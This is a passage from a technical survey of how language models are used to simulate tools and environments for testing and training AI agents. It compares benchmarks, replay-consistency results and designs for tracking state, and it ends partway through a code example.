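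Seven models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then acted as agents in both the real and the simulated environments. The consistency ratio compares their success:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate of simulated actions replayed in the real environment}}{\text{success rate of the agent in the real environment}}$$

The table shows the results for the Qwen simulator. The success rates are averages over the seven agents.

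| Environment | Single replies exactly right | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The Llama simulator had ratios of 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76. For single calls in StableToolBench, both simulators wrote the exact reply about 49 per cent of the time.

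Many mistakes evidently did little harm. If one wrong reply always ruined a task, an accuracy of 98.6 per cent would leave only 71 per cent of 24-turn sessions intact, but the consistency ratio for SciWorld is 0.91. In TextWorld, many replies that count as wrong describe the same room in other words. Exact accuracy on single replies is therefore a poor guide to the outcome of a whole session. WebShop scores higher than TextWorld on this measure but has a much lower consistency ratio.

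The ratio for WebShop is low mostly because agents found the right product less often in the simulated shop than in the real one. Few of the losses came from replay, as the success rate was 21.8 per cent in the simulation and 20.1 per cent on replay. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of search results, which the simulator couldn't reproduce. When they started sessions with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A shop's catalogue is fixed but unseen by the simulator, so the main problem here was missing facts, not a failure to track changes.

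TextWorld has the opposite pattern. GPT-4o-mini won 97 per cent of games in the real environment and every game in the simulator, but only 69 per cent of its action sequences from the simulator worked when replayed in the real game. So in nearly a third of its simulated games, the simulator reported success for actions that failed in the real game. Every action sequence from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on replay.

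Weaker agents had lower ratios in most environments, probably because they tried actions that GPT-4o rarely took in the training data. To test this, Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 GPT-4o sessions and another on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four, but its ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 with the second simulator. The average for those four agents hardly changed. A simulator that works well with a competent agent may therefore do worse with a beginner who types unusual or invalid commands.

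The consistency ratio is a limited measure of fidelity because it compares only success rates. Errors that don't affect the outcome leave it unchanged, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The ratio can also exceed 1, as with GPT-4.1 in ALFWorld, where replayed actions succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the agent itself only 67 per cent. In SciWorld, 46 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's simulated sessions ended in success, but 58 per cent succeeded on replay, so the simulator must have missed some successes. Comparing the replies at each step would show where a simulation first went wrong.

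Replay is also a strict test of a session because it keeps the actions fixed. In the real ALFWorld, an agent that saw its `put` command fail could have tried a different command. Replay also needs a real environment that a developer can safely run, which the simulation is often meant to replace.

A simulator that drifts over a long session can still be useful over a short one. Li and colleagues let agents in the real WebShop use a simulator to predict the result of a purchase before committing to it. With up to ten of these checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29 to 35 per cent. Each check needs only one prediction from a real history, so errors cannot build up.

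## Measured difficulty across kinds of tools, and the effect on agents trained with them

In the WebShop checks, a simulator made one prediction at a time from a real history. AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen team released with its own simulators in June 2026, tests the same kind of prediction in seven kinds of environment. Models score much higher on its terminals than on its search engine, even though terminals have more state to track, so tracking state is not always the hardest part of simulation.

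### Seven kinds of environment

The Qwen team built the benchmark by having five AI models work as agents on tasks from nine existing test sets, and recording their actions and the real environments' replies. In each of the 2,170 samples, a simulator receives the real history up to a certain turn and the agent's next action, and has to write the environment's reply. Samples from text-based environments come from the first turn of a session, the last turn and three turns in between.

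GPT-5.2 acts as the judge and compares each simulated reply with the real one. It rates the reply from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency with earlier turns, realism and quality (being complete without being wordy). The score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher scores as judges but ranked the models in almost the same order.

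| Environment | Lowest of 16 models | Highest | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 55.5 | 70.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Apps and databases reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | 43.0 | 70.1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Software engineering | 37.4 | 68.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |
| Android phone | 51.9 | 61.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Terminal | 41.6 | 59.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web pages | 46.5 | 54.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
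| Search | 18.8 | 37.8 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |

Search was the hardest environment for all 16 models. The best search score was lower than the worst score in every other environment except software engineering, where MiniMax-M2.7 scored 37.4.

### Why search scores so low

*Qwen-AgentWorld* classes search as stateless, but the web is closer to a fixed, unseen world. Because that world is real, a search simulator needs facts that the transcript doesn't contain. Factuality was the lowest of the five ratings under all three judges. When the Qwen team trained its smaller simulator with reinforcement learning, the average factuality rating rose from 2.03 to 2.26, and consistency rose from 2.81 to 3.10.

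The judge's instructions widen the gap. For a terminal, output that follows from the session must match the real output exactly, but the contents of files that existed before the session only need to be plausible, as do software versions, process numbers and times. For search, facts and sources that appear in the real results must match. Terminal scores would presumably fall too if the judge required the actual text of every unopened file.

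Low search scores must come partly from general weaknesses in simulating an environment, not only from missing facts. In one experiment, the Qwen team trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone, and its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its search score also rose, from 20.2 to 32.0, although terminal sessions can't have taught it much about the contents of the web.

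The benchmark also leaves out the main difficulty of simulating a stateful system, which is that early errors carry into later steps. Every sample starts from the true history, so a terminal simulator that wrongly reports a file as deleted loses points only once.

### Checks of consistency alone

A second set of tests in *Qwen-AgentWorld* measures consistency separately from factual knowledge. A program checks whether a reply is consistent with something that an earlier turn established, such as the new contents of a file or a changed database record. The table compares these results with the judge's overall scores, averaged over the 15 models evaluated on both.

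| Environment | Overall score | Consistency checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 63 | 71% |
| Search | 28 | 63% |
| Terminal | 51 | 44% |
| Software engineering | 58 | 38% |

All 15 models passed more consistency checks in search than in either the terminal or software engineering. GPT-5.4 scored only 1.5 points higher in search than in software engineering, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30 points higher. So it is harder for models to stay consistent with a changing file system than with earlier search results, even though they simulate the file system better overall.

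The MCP tools don't fit a simple division between stateless and stateful. They include databases that the agent can change, yet most models passed more checks on the MCP tools than on search. This may be because such tools often return structured records with explicit identifiers, so much of the current state is in the transcript, whereas a command like `mv` prints nothing. The comparison is rough because the Qwen team selected the cases and wrote the checks separately for each environment.

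Training a model as a simulator helped most in environments whose state changes. It raised the larger Qwen model's pass rate from 32 to 57 per cent in software engineering and from 43 to 51 per cent in the terminal. In search, the rate fell from 67 to 62 per cent.

All these scores come from models available by June 2026, so they may understate current models' abilities. Long and colleagues have since used GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as simulators on AgentWorldBench. That benchmark tests only one step at a time, so they added complete sessions and replayed the actions in the real environment. *GlobeBench* (2026) breaks down its results by how far back in the history each question reaches and how widely an action's effects spread. *World Agent* (2026) has eight models, including Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, maintain a world over many rounds. It counts a run as derailed if the model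 completes at least half of the first round's work but later falls below a fifth.

### Simulators as training partners

Developers often want a simulator to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, the simulator returns results for its tool calls, and a program or another model rewards good attempts. The useful measure of such a simulator is how well the trained agent performs with real tools.

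Cost is one motive for simulating tools, since training can require millions of tool calls, and search services charge for each one and limit their number. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate more than 20,000 tools. An agent trained on its simulated search results scored 0.417 when tested with the real search engine, compared with 0.424 for an agent trained with the real engine. Training with the simulator took about an hour and a half, compared with nine hours with the real engine. During training, the simulator received the correct answer to each question and wrote search results around it, so it didn't have to supply the facts itself.

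The method was less reliable for a document-retrieval tool unlike any in the simulator's training data. The agent's performance improved until about step 40 and then collapsed, which Ren and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. An agent trained with the simulator for 30 steps and the real tool for the next 70 did as well as one trained with the real tool throughout, but this reduced the time by only about 15 per cent.

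A stateless tool can also be hard to simulate. One such tool compiles a program for a graphics processor, runs it and measures its speed. Its result doesn't depend on earlier calls, but predicting that result without running the program takes specialized knowledge, so Ren and colleagues had to train the simulator further on this tool. Using the simulator then cut the agent's training time from 17 hours to an hour and a half. After this training, the agent matched or beat the standard code's speed in 5 per cent of tasks, up from none before. An agent trained with the real tool did so in 8 per cent.

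The *GTM* simulator also did worse in conversations with several turns. A judge accepted 95.5 per cent of its replies to single calls and 86.7 per cent in longer conversations. Trouble keeping track of state may not explain the drop, since the judge found 99 per cent of the longer conversations consistent with their context. The share without logical contradictions fell more than the share consistent with context, from 97 to 90 per cent.

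### Stateful tools and a smaller toolbox

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* compares training on stateless and stateful tools. Its method, TRUSTEE, uses one small model, Qwen3-8B, to generate the tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and reward the agent. The agent in the comparison was Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no assistant training. The table shows the agent's scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool use in two single-turn parts (Non-Live and Live) and one multi-turn part.

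| Training | Non-Live | Live | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Simulated stateless tools | 83.9 | 72.5 | 7.9 |
| Simulated stateful tools | 74.6 | 51.2 | 1.0 |

Training on stateful tools helped less than training on stateless ones, especially in multi-turn tasks, where one might expect it to help most. The stateful tools also came from a much smaller collection, so the agent practised on a narrower range of tasks. The study mentions both statefulness and this narrower practice as possible explanations, but can't separate their effects.

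Poor simulation is a less likely cause. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the simulated stateful tools 4.82 out of 5 and the stateless ones 3.77, based on 100 sessions of each. A judge that reads only the transcript can more easily assess whether replies are coherent than whether a real tool would have given them. Still, the ratings show no sign that the simulator handled state badly. Training with a far larger simulator, Qwen3.5-397B, produced better agents in only two of nine comparisons.

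The sessions lasted at most six agent turns, so state drift had little time to develop. The Qwen team trained agents in simulated sessions of up to 50 turns, on everyday office work such as sorting email and managing files. In these longer sessions, the choice of simulator affected how much the agent improved. With the specially trained Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, an agent's scores on two tests with real software rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, the scores after training were 66.7 and 47.8.

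*Qwen-AgentWorld* concludes from its experiments that "State is the bottleneck". It argues that simulated training works only if the simulator starts with a detailed enough description of the environment. The main evidence comes from agents that used MCP tools.

| Agent's training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
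| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions specified how the simulator should respond at each turn and what final state a successful agent should reach. They also required it to introduce errors and withhold some results, which made the tasks harder. The comparison therefore shows that guidance helps, but it doesn't isolate the value of a detailed starting state. It is still plausible that a detailed starting state helps, because a simulator without a description of a database's contents has to make up the records.

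### When a cached reply goes out of date

Reinforcement learning usually has an agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If the simulator generates a different shopping cart each time, the comparison is unfair. SynthAgent, a system for training small agents, avoids this by storing the simulator's reply to each call and returning it whenever the agent repeats the call within the same task.

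This kind of cache makes any tool stateless, because the same call always gets the same reply. That works for a calculator, and even for a fixed but unseen world, but it fails once the agent changes something.

*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to remove every item over 20 dollars from a food-delivery cart. The agent calls `show_cart` and sees five items, including a steak and a salmon dish, with a total of 126.00 dollars. It removes both dishes and calls `show_cart` again. A cache would return the original list, as if neither removal had worked. The paper's simulator uses the call history to return the three remaining items, with a total of 67.96 dollars. The new total includes tax at the same rate as the first, about 8.5 per cent, although no reply states the rate.

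A developer could delete a cached reply whenever a later call might have made it out of date. But the program would then need rules for which calls affect which replies, and the simulator was supposed to supply that information.

#### The same training data with and without memory

Lee and colleagues used their simulator to produce 13,506 training sessions with 65 invented applications. They then trained seven Qwen models, ranging from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate the agent in those sessions. They tested the models on AppWorld, where a typical task takes 45 calls to everyday apps, and OfficeBench, which covers office software. Neither test shares any applications with the training data.

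To measure the value of tracking state, they repeated the whole procedure with a simulator that was given only the current call, not the earlier ones. The table shows the average percentage of tasks the seven models completed.

| Test | Before training | Simulator without history | Simulator with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 16 | 40 | 52 |
| AppWorld, challenge tasks | 9 | 30 | 42 |
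| OfficeBench, two applications | 49 | 51 | 67 |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 30 | 34 | 42 |

The simulator with history produced better agents in all 28 combinations of model and test. On AppWorld, however, agents achieved about two-thirds of the improvement without the history. They can evidently learn much about calling tools in the right format and order from a simulator that keeps no record of their actions. On OfficeBench, most of the improvement depended on the history.

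SynthAgent's training data did much worse, leaving most models below their starting scores. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because its replies are cached. But their own simulator without history can't reflect an agent's changes either, and agents trained with it did far better, so other differences between the two sets of data must explain much of SynthAgent's poor result.

Their simulator also made more mistakes when replies depended on state. A judge checked 26,716 replies from 1,000 successful sessions and found 96.0 per cent valid. Among the 469 replies that had to reflect an earlier change, 88.7 per cent were valid, so the error rate was nearly three times as high. These replies had already passed an automatic check, and the simulator tried again when a reply failed, so its first drafts were probably worse. The result agrees with the low scores on state-changing calls in *EnvSimBench*,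 and it comes from complete simulated sessions, where earlier mistakes could persist.

The variety of tools also mattered. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of subject areas from three to twelve but kept the number of sessions at 3,524, the best model's overall score rose from 62.5 to 67.7 per cent. This makes the smaller set of tools a more credible explanation for TRUSTEE's weaker results with stateful tools.

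### False facts and false transitions

Even after filtering, the average session in Lee and colleagues' data contained about one invalid reply, but the agents still improved. Whether an error harms an agent depends on what the agent learns from it.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* gives the example of a simulated weather service that reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle. Even if the day was actually dry, the agent learns to pick the right tool, supply the right city and date, and base its answer on the reply. The reply describes a possible world other than the real one, $w$, but the way to get a forecast is the same in both.

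A false transition changes the rule $T$ that links actions to their results. If a simulated terminal lets an ordinary user run `apt install tree`, as in the earlier example, the agent completes its task and receives a reward, so training makes it more likely to use a command that will fail on a real machine. If a simulated cart never changes, an agent could learn to repeat deletions that have already worked, or to stop checking the cart.

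False facts in a simulator's output harm training when the reward depends on real facts. If a simulated search returns the wrong winner of an election, an agent that reads the result carefully gets the question wrong and loses its reward. Ren and colleagues avoided this by giving their simulator the answers. An agent may also remember invented facts and later repeat them as true.

The Qwen team dealt with both problems by building 1,000 fictional environments, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. The questions and answers came from the same database, so false facts couldn't lead to wrong rewards. The agent had to search because it couldn't answer from memory. Its score on WideSearch, a test that requires collecting information from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6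 over the same 60 training steps.

Models simulated search less accurately than the other environments, yet training agents in simulated search produced one of the largest improvements. A simulator can therefore be useful for training even if it scores low on reproducing the real web.

The simulated search engine differed from a real one because the Qwen team instructed it to leave full answers out of its summaries, so agents had to open the pages. By the end of training, they opened about 4.0 pages per task, up from 2.5, while agents trained with the live search engine opened 1.5. Opening more pages helped on WideSearch, which rewards thoroughness, but it could waste time where a summary already contains the answer. Deliberate changes like this one are useful as long as real systems sometimes behave the same way.

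### Testing agents in simulated workplaces

A simulator can also stand in for workplaces that are too risky or private to test agents in, such as a hospital ward or a nuclear plant. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 382 tasks from 100 kinds of professional work. Each task has a set of tools, a starting state and a description of how that state should change. Gemini 3 Flash simulates the tools, and an automatic check determines whether the agent completed the task.

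The simulator can deliberately make the workplace unreliable. Nine models completed an average of 67.5 per cent of tasks under normal conditions, 62.6 per cent when some calls returned obvious errors such as timeouts, and 53.4 per cent when replies lacked data or contained old values without any error message. One of these faults is an out-of-date cached reply, which SynthAgent's design can produce unintentionally.

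In a test, a simulator's mistake can fail an agent that did nothing wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore ran eight agents on the same tasks with three different simulators. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 68.6 | 28.3 |
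| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 52.4 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 25.4 |
| Average | 67.9 | 63.4 | 29.3 |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent with every simulator, but agents did by far the worst when GPT-5.2 simulated the workplace. Skill at using tools evidently doesn't guarantee skill at simulating them. Part of the drop may arise because Hu and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could solve with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator. But agents did almost as well with Qwen 3.5 Plus as with Gemini 3 Flash, so changing the simulator doesn't necessarily cause such a large drop.

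#### Who made the mistake?

Hu and colleagues describe three failures with GPT-5.2 as the simulator. The details leave some doubt about their conclusion that the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, acted correctly each time.

In a simulated emergency department, the agent had to discharge a patient from Room 2 and move another patient into the vacated room. GPT-5.2, acting as the simulator, invented two other empty rooms, and the agent used one of them. Adding the rooms was a simulator error, but the agent also ignored the instruction to use the vacated room. When Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, no other room was free, so the agent couldn't make this mistake.

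In the second case, GPT-5.2 correctly left a database specialist out of a staff list, because the specialist was in tier 2 and the agent had asked for staff in tier 3 or higher. In the run with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent had asked for tier 2 or higher.

The third case involved the return of a product delivered in November 2023 with a 30-day return period. GPT-5.2 assumed the current year was 2026 and rejected the return as too late. Hu and colleagues call this an invented rule because the task didn't include an instruction to check the date, though many real shops would also have rejected the return. *EnvSimBench* contains clearer examples, such as the three models that rejected valid latitudes.

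The three failures arose from the starting state, the agent's query and the rules of the workplace. None involved forgetting an earlier change, so better tracking of changes wouldn't have prevented them.

#### Rankings and scores

A simulated test could still rank agents correctly even if its scores were too low. Tests simulated by Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked 24 of the 28 pairs of agents (85.7 per cent) in the same order. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that rankings are reliable when the simulator is good enough, and say the four disagreements reflect small differences between mid-ranked agents.

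One reversal was not small. Kimi K2.5 scored ten points higher than MiniMax M2.7 with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, but two points lower with Qwen 3.5 Plus. The 85.7 per cent figure is also less impressive because agents failed most tasks with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, yet by the scores in the table it still kept 21 of the 28 pairs in the same order as Gemini 3 Flash, with one tie. Agreement on rankings is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate.

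Hu and colleagues recommend checking that tasks are still solvable after any change of simulator. They also caution that their simulators reproduce how a workplace operates better than the exact data it holds. A simulated pharmacy can show whether an agent checks for drug interactions before approving a prescription, but the interactions it lists may not be real.

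## Keeping the state outside the model

The shopping-cart simulator in *Simulate to Generalize* needed the earlier calls because the cart's contents were recorded nowhere else. A program could instead store the contents and add them to the prompt with each new call, so the model would need none of the earlier calls.

This works because a stateful system, $(s', o) = T(s, a)$, depends on the past only through its state $s$. If the caller supplies $s$ with the action $a$ and gets back $s'$ with the output $o$, $T$ is a stateless function, because the same pair $(s, a)$ has the same correct answer whatever happened before.

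### A shopping cart in five separate calls

Suppose a shop sells mugs for 8 dollars and lamps for 30, and the coupon TEN takes 10 per cent off. The prompt for every call includes these rules.

| State passed in | Action | Output | State returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | `add mug 2` | Added | 2 mugs |
| 2 mugs | `add lamp 1` | Added | 2 mugs, 1 lamp |
| 2 mugs, 1 lamp | `coupon TEN` | Accepted | 2 mugs, 1 lamp, TEN |
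| 2 mugs, 1 lamp, TEN | `remove mug 1` | Removed | 1 mug, 1 lamp, TEN |
| 1 mug, 1 lamp, TEN | `total` | $34.20 | unchanged |

Here the last row contains everything the model needs, whereas in an ordinary chat it would have to work out the total from all four earlier commands. Something still has to compute each new state and pass it to the next call, and designs differ in how much of this they leave to a model.

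The state also has to include everything from the past that can still matter. If the shop accepts each coupon only once and lets customers remove coupons, this record is incomplete because it doesn't show whether a customer has already used and removed TEN.

A model that is given the state doesn't have to reconstruct it from the history, but it can still get the transition wrong. In *EnvSimBench*, the large models mispredicted most changes even though they had the full state. If the next call starts from the wrong state, the error carries over.

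When each transition is simple, however, this method can work for a very long time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to produce the whole list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

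Meyerson and colleagues called GPT-4.1 mini separately for each move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the program passed to the next call.

Even one error in 1,000 calls would have ruined the run, so the program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability $p$ and all wrong calls agree with one another, the right answer wins by a lead of $k$ votes with probability

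$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, if errors are independent. The program also discarded badly formatted replies and those over 750 tokens, which were more likely to be wrong. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error, although one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

Voting on exact answers suits a system with only one correct next state. It would work for the cart's total, but not for the text of a file that the model has to invent, because each call might invent something different.

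### Printing the state in every reply

In the simplest design, the model writes out the complete state each time, as in the early spreadsheet prompt or when printing a chess position after every move. The model both updates the state and copies the parts that haven't changed.

Copying can introduce errors even when a command changes nothing. If a model copies each of 200 records correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it gets the whole list right only 82 per cent of the time. Older printouts also stay in the transcript, and the model may use one by mistake, as ChatGPT seems to have done when it repeated an old directory listing in Neal's session. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by including only the latest position in the prompt.

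A visible printout lets the user spot mistakes, but it can't include anything the user isn't supposed to see. It also takes up space in every reply, so it suits a chessboard better than a file system.

### A record that a model updates

A program can keep the record out of the user's sight and give it to the model at each turn, like the private working memory for Hangman. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, use such a record at PayPal to generate practice conversations for customer-service agents. Each scenario starts with facts such as account balances and past transactions. When the agent calls a tool, one model writes the tool's response and another updates the record:

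$$r_t \sim \text{LLM}_{\text{tool}}(\mathcal{T}, S_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad S_t = \text{LLM}_{\text{state}}(S_{t-1}, a_t, r_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the call, $r_t$ the response, $S_t$ the record and $\mathcal{T}$ a description of the tool. Only a tool call with write permission may add a new fact to the record.

This rule is an instruction in a prompt, so the model can break it. The order of the two steps adds another risk, because the second model takes the first model's response as an input. If a customer with 20 dollars tries to send 50 and the first model wrongly confirms the payment, the second may record a balance of minus 30 dollars. Khedar and colleagues run the second model at temperature 0 to prevent drift, but this only makes its updates more repeatable, including the wrong ones. They acknowledge that it is "still an LLM, not a database" and may mishandle transactions that change several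 records or are partly reversed.

Khedar and colleagues report an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results over 49,331 conversations, and they attribute this score to the record. The score is weak evidence that the record was accurate, because it measures only whether the agent made things up. The judge was also a language model that they had not yet calibrated against human ratings.

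In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), also at PayPal, have a model rebuild the record from the full history after every tool call, so an error in one version doesn't automatically pass to the next. The drawback is that the model must again reconstruct the state from a growing transcript.

Three people checked 50 of these records, and the majority judged 92 per cent of them correct. If a model updated a record with the same accuracy at each call and nothing repaired its errors, the record would be correct after ten calls only 43 per cent of the time. Worse records also led the simulated tools to return made-up information more often. When Chuang and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o to keep the record, the share of conversations in which this happened rose from 1.3 to 3.6 per cent. Leaving facts out of the starting record had a similar effect.

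### Trace2Env: a program that checks each change

In Trace2Env, which Long and colleagues published in October 2026, the model proposes changes to the state, and a program decides whether to store them. The system is for developers who can't run the original software but have recordings of people or agents using it.

#### Worldbook, state and memory

Before the simulation starts, GPT-5.6 Sol turns the recordings into what Long and colleagues call a worldbook, which stays fixed from then on. It contains:

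- schemas, which list the possible actions and the variables that make up the state
- evidence, which consists of recorded actions and the system's exact replies
- rules, constraints and conventions that the model has inferred from the evidence
- references from each inferred rule to the recordings that support it

The terminal's worldbook came from 20 recorded sessions with 334 turns. Its 29 state variables include the files, the installed programs, the working directory and whether a running program controls the screen.

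Each simulated session also has its own state and a memory of earlier actions and replies. Keeping these separate from the worldbook prevents facts from leaking between sessions. For example, a recording that shows how `cat` displays a file is not evidence that the file exists in the new session. The session's state is deliberately incomplete, and the simulator treats anything missing from it as unknown. The state should explicitly mark deleted files as deleted, because a file missing from it might still exist.

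#### One command, step by step

Suppose the user types `rm report.txt`.

1. The program finds relevant entries in the worldbook and labels each one as supporting evidence, uncertain evidence or an example of the format only.
2. The model can look up more rules and recordings, check the state and memory, and try out changes on a copy. It can make up to eight such requests.
3. The model proposes an empty reply and a change that marks the file as deleted.
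4. The program applies the change to a copy of the state. It checks that the variable exists, that actions may change it, that the new value has the right type and that the result breaks no known constraint.
5. If the change passes, the program stores the new state and adds the command and reply to the memory.

A later `cat report.txt` then starts from a state in which the file is gone, although the `rm` command printed nothing.

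The check in step 4, which Long and colleagues call the validation gate, can catch malformed changes, such as a number in a text field. But it can accept a well-formed change that is wrong, such as deleting the wrong file. In the reported experiments, the program also sent the model's reply to the user even when it had rejected the changes. A simulated terminal could therefore report a successful installation that wasn't recorded in its state. A stricter setting records a failure instead.

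#### What happened on replay

Long and colleagues used Li and colleagues' replay test on two text games, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator. With direct prompting, they gave the simulator the history and a description of the game.

| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, direct prompting | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
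| SciWorld, direct prompting | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In ALFWorld, direct prompting gave a higher success rate than the real game, but almost none of those successes were real. Its consistency ratio was 0.03, compared with 0.91 for Trace2Env.

Forgetting may explain little of the 3 per cent. Most ALFWorld tasks end with the player putting an object somewhere, so a simulator that wrongly accepts `put` commands, as in the tissue-box example, could ruin many sessions even if it remembered every earlier event. With Trace2Env, the agent in that example recovered by typing `help`, which listed the valid command `move`.

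Trace2Env needed only 40 recorded sessions for ALFWorld and no training. Li and colleagues' simulator had a ratio of 0.96, but they trained it on 40,000 sessions. The agents and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

The SciWorld result is weaker. It covers only 40 tasks, so the difference between 45 and 60 per cent is six tasks and could be due to chance. Even with Trace2Env, nearly a third of the simulated successes failed on replay. The worldbook came from 30 ideal solutions to measurement tasks, which probably contained few rejected commands for the simulator to learn from.

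#### Which parts helped

Long and colleagues also tested single replies in seven environments. Trace2Env raised the average score from 69.5 to 75.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 68.7 to 75.8 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Just pasting worldbook material into the prompt raised the scores to 74.4 and 74.9, so most of the improvement came from the added knowledge.

The table shows what happened on the terminal when they removed parts of the system, again with GPT-5.6 Sol.

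| System | Score | Model calls per reply | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 55.8 | 1.0 | about $0.04 |
| Worldbook in the prompt | 59.1 | 1.0 | $0.05 |
| Trace2Env without a worldbook or state | 60.1 | 1.4 | $0.04 |
| Trace2Env with one fixed lookup | 63.1 | 2.4 | $0.05 |
| Trace2Env without state tracking | 63.9 | 3.3 | $0.14 |
| Complete Trace2Env | 64.9 | 5.0 | $0.19 |

State tracking added only about one point, with a standard error of 0.8. This test can't measure the full value of state tracking, because every question came with the true history, so the simulator's own mistakes never carried over. Mistakes could carry over in the two games, but there Long and colleagues compared only the complete system with direct prompting. The large difference on replay therefore doesn't show how much the stored state contributed.

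Adding recorded evidence to the schemas raised the terminal score by 2.5 points, while adding only notes and inferred rules didn't help. The worldbook helped most on terminal tasks that appeared in the recordings, where it raised the score by 17.9 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.9 with DeepSeek. On other tasks, the gains were 3.7 and 0.6 points, and the 0.6-point gain could be due to chance.

### Keeping a world running through tools

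Even with a reliable store, a model can leave out events or record the wrong ones. *World Agent*, published in September 2026, tests for these errors by giving a model a story in rounds and having it carry out the events with tools. Only the engine, a conventional program, writes the state. It rejects malformed operations but doesn't add missing events or check that the recorded ones make sense.

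In one example, a courier carries a card to a gate, and a guard uses it to open the gate. A model could have both characters arrive and the gate open but leave out the courier handing over the card. The final state would look right even though the guard never had the card.

The benchmark therefore scores completion of the required events separately from correctness of the relations between them, such as cause, order and overlap in time. A language model judges whether the events happened, and programs then check the relations. On the nine cases that all eight models attempted, completion scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 and relation scores from 0.51 to 0.74. Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest on both.

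Each case comes in three versions. The easiest gives the model the object types, the objects and their abilities. In the middle version the model has to define the abilities itself, and in the hardest it starts with only a map. On average, models got 68 per cent of causal relations right in the easiest version and 36 per cent in the hardest. Inventing a world's rules can be even harder than applying them. *World Agent* calls causality the weakest component for every model, but in the middle version seven of the eight did worse at defining the missing abilities than at causality.

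In a second part of the benchmark, models used short descriptions of a world's rules to predict how the world would develop. Without feedback, their average score fell from 0.27 at the start to 0.04 at the end. When the engine returned the true state changes after each action, the score fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. The engine already had the correct rules, but a language model simulating a system on its own can pass on only the state it has worked out, which may be wrong.

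### Code that a model writes once

A model can also write a program that simulates the system and then leave the session to that program. The program both stores the state and computes every change. For the shopping cart, the code could look like this:

```python
PRICES = {"mug": 8, "lamp": 30}

class Cart:
    def __init__(self):
        self.items = {}
        self.coupon = None

    def add(self, name, n):
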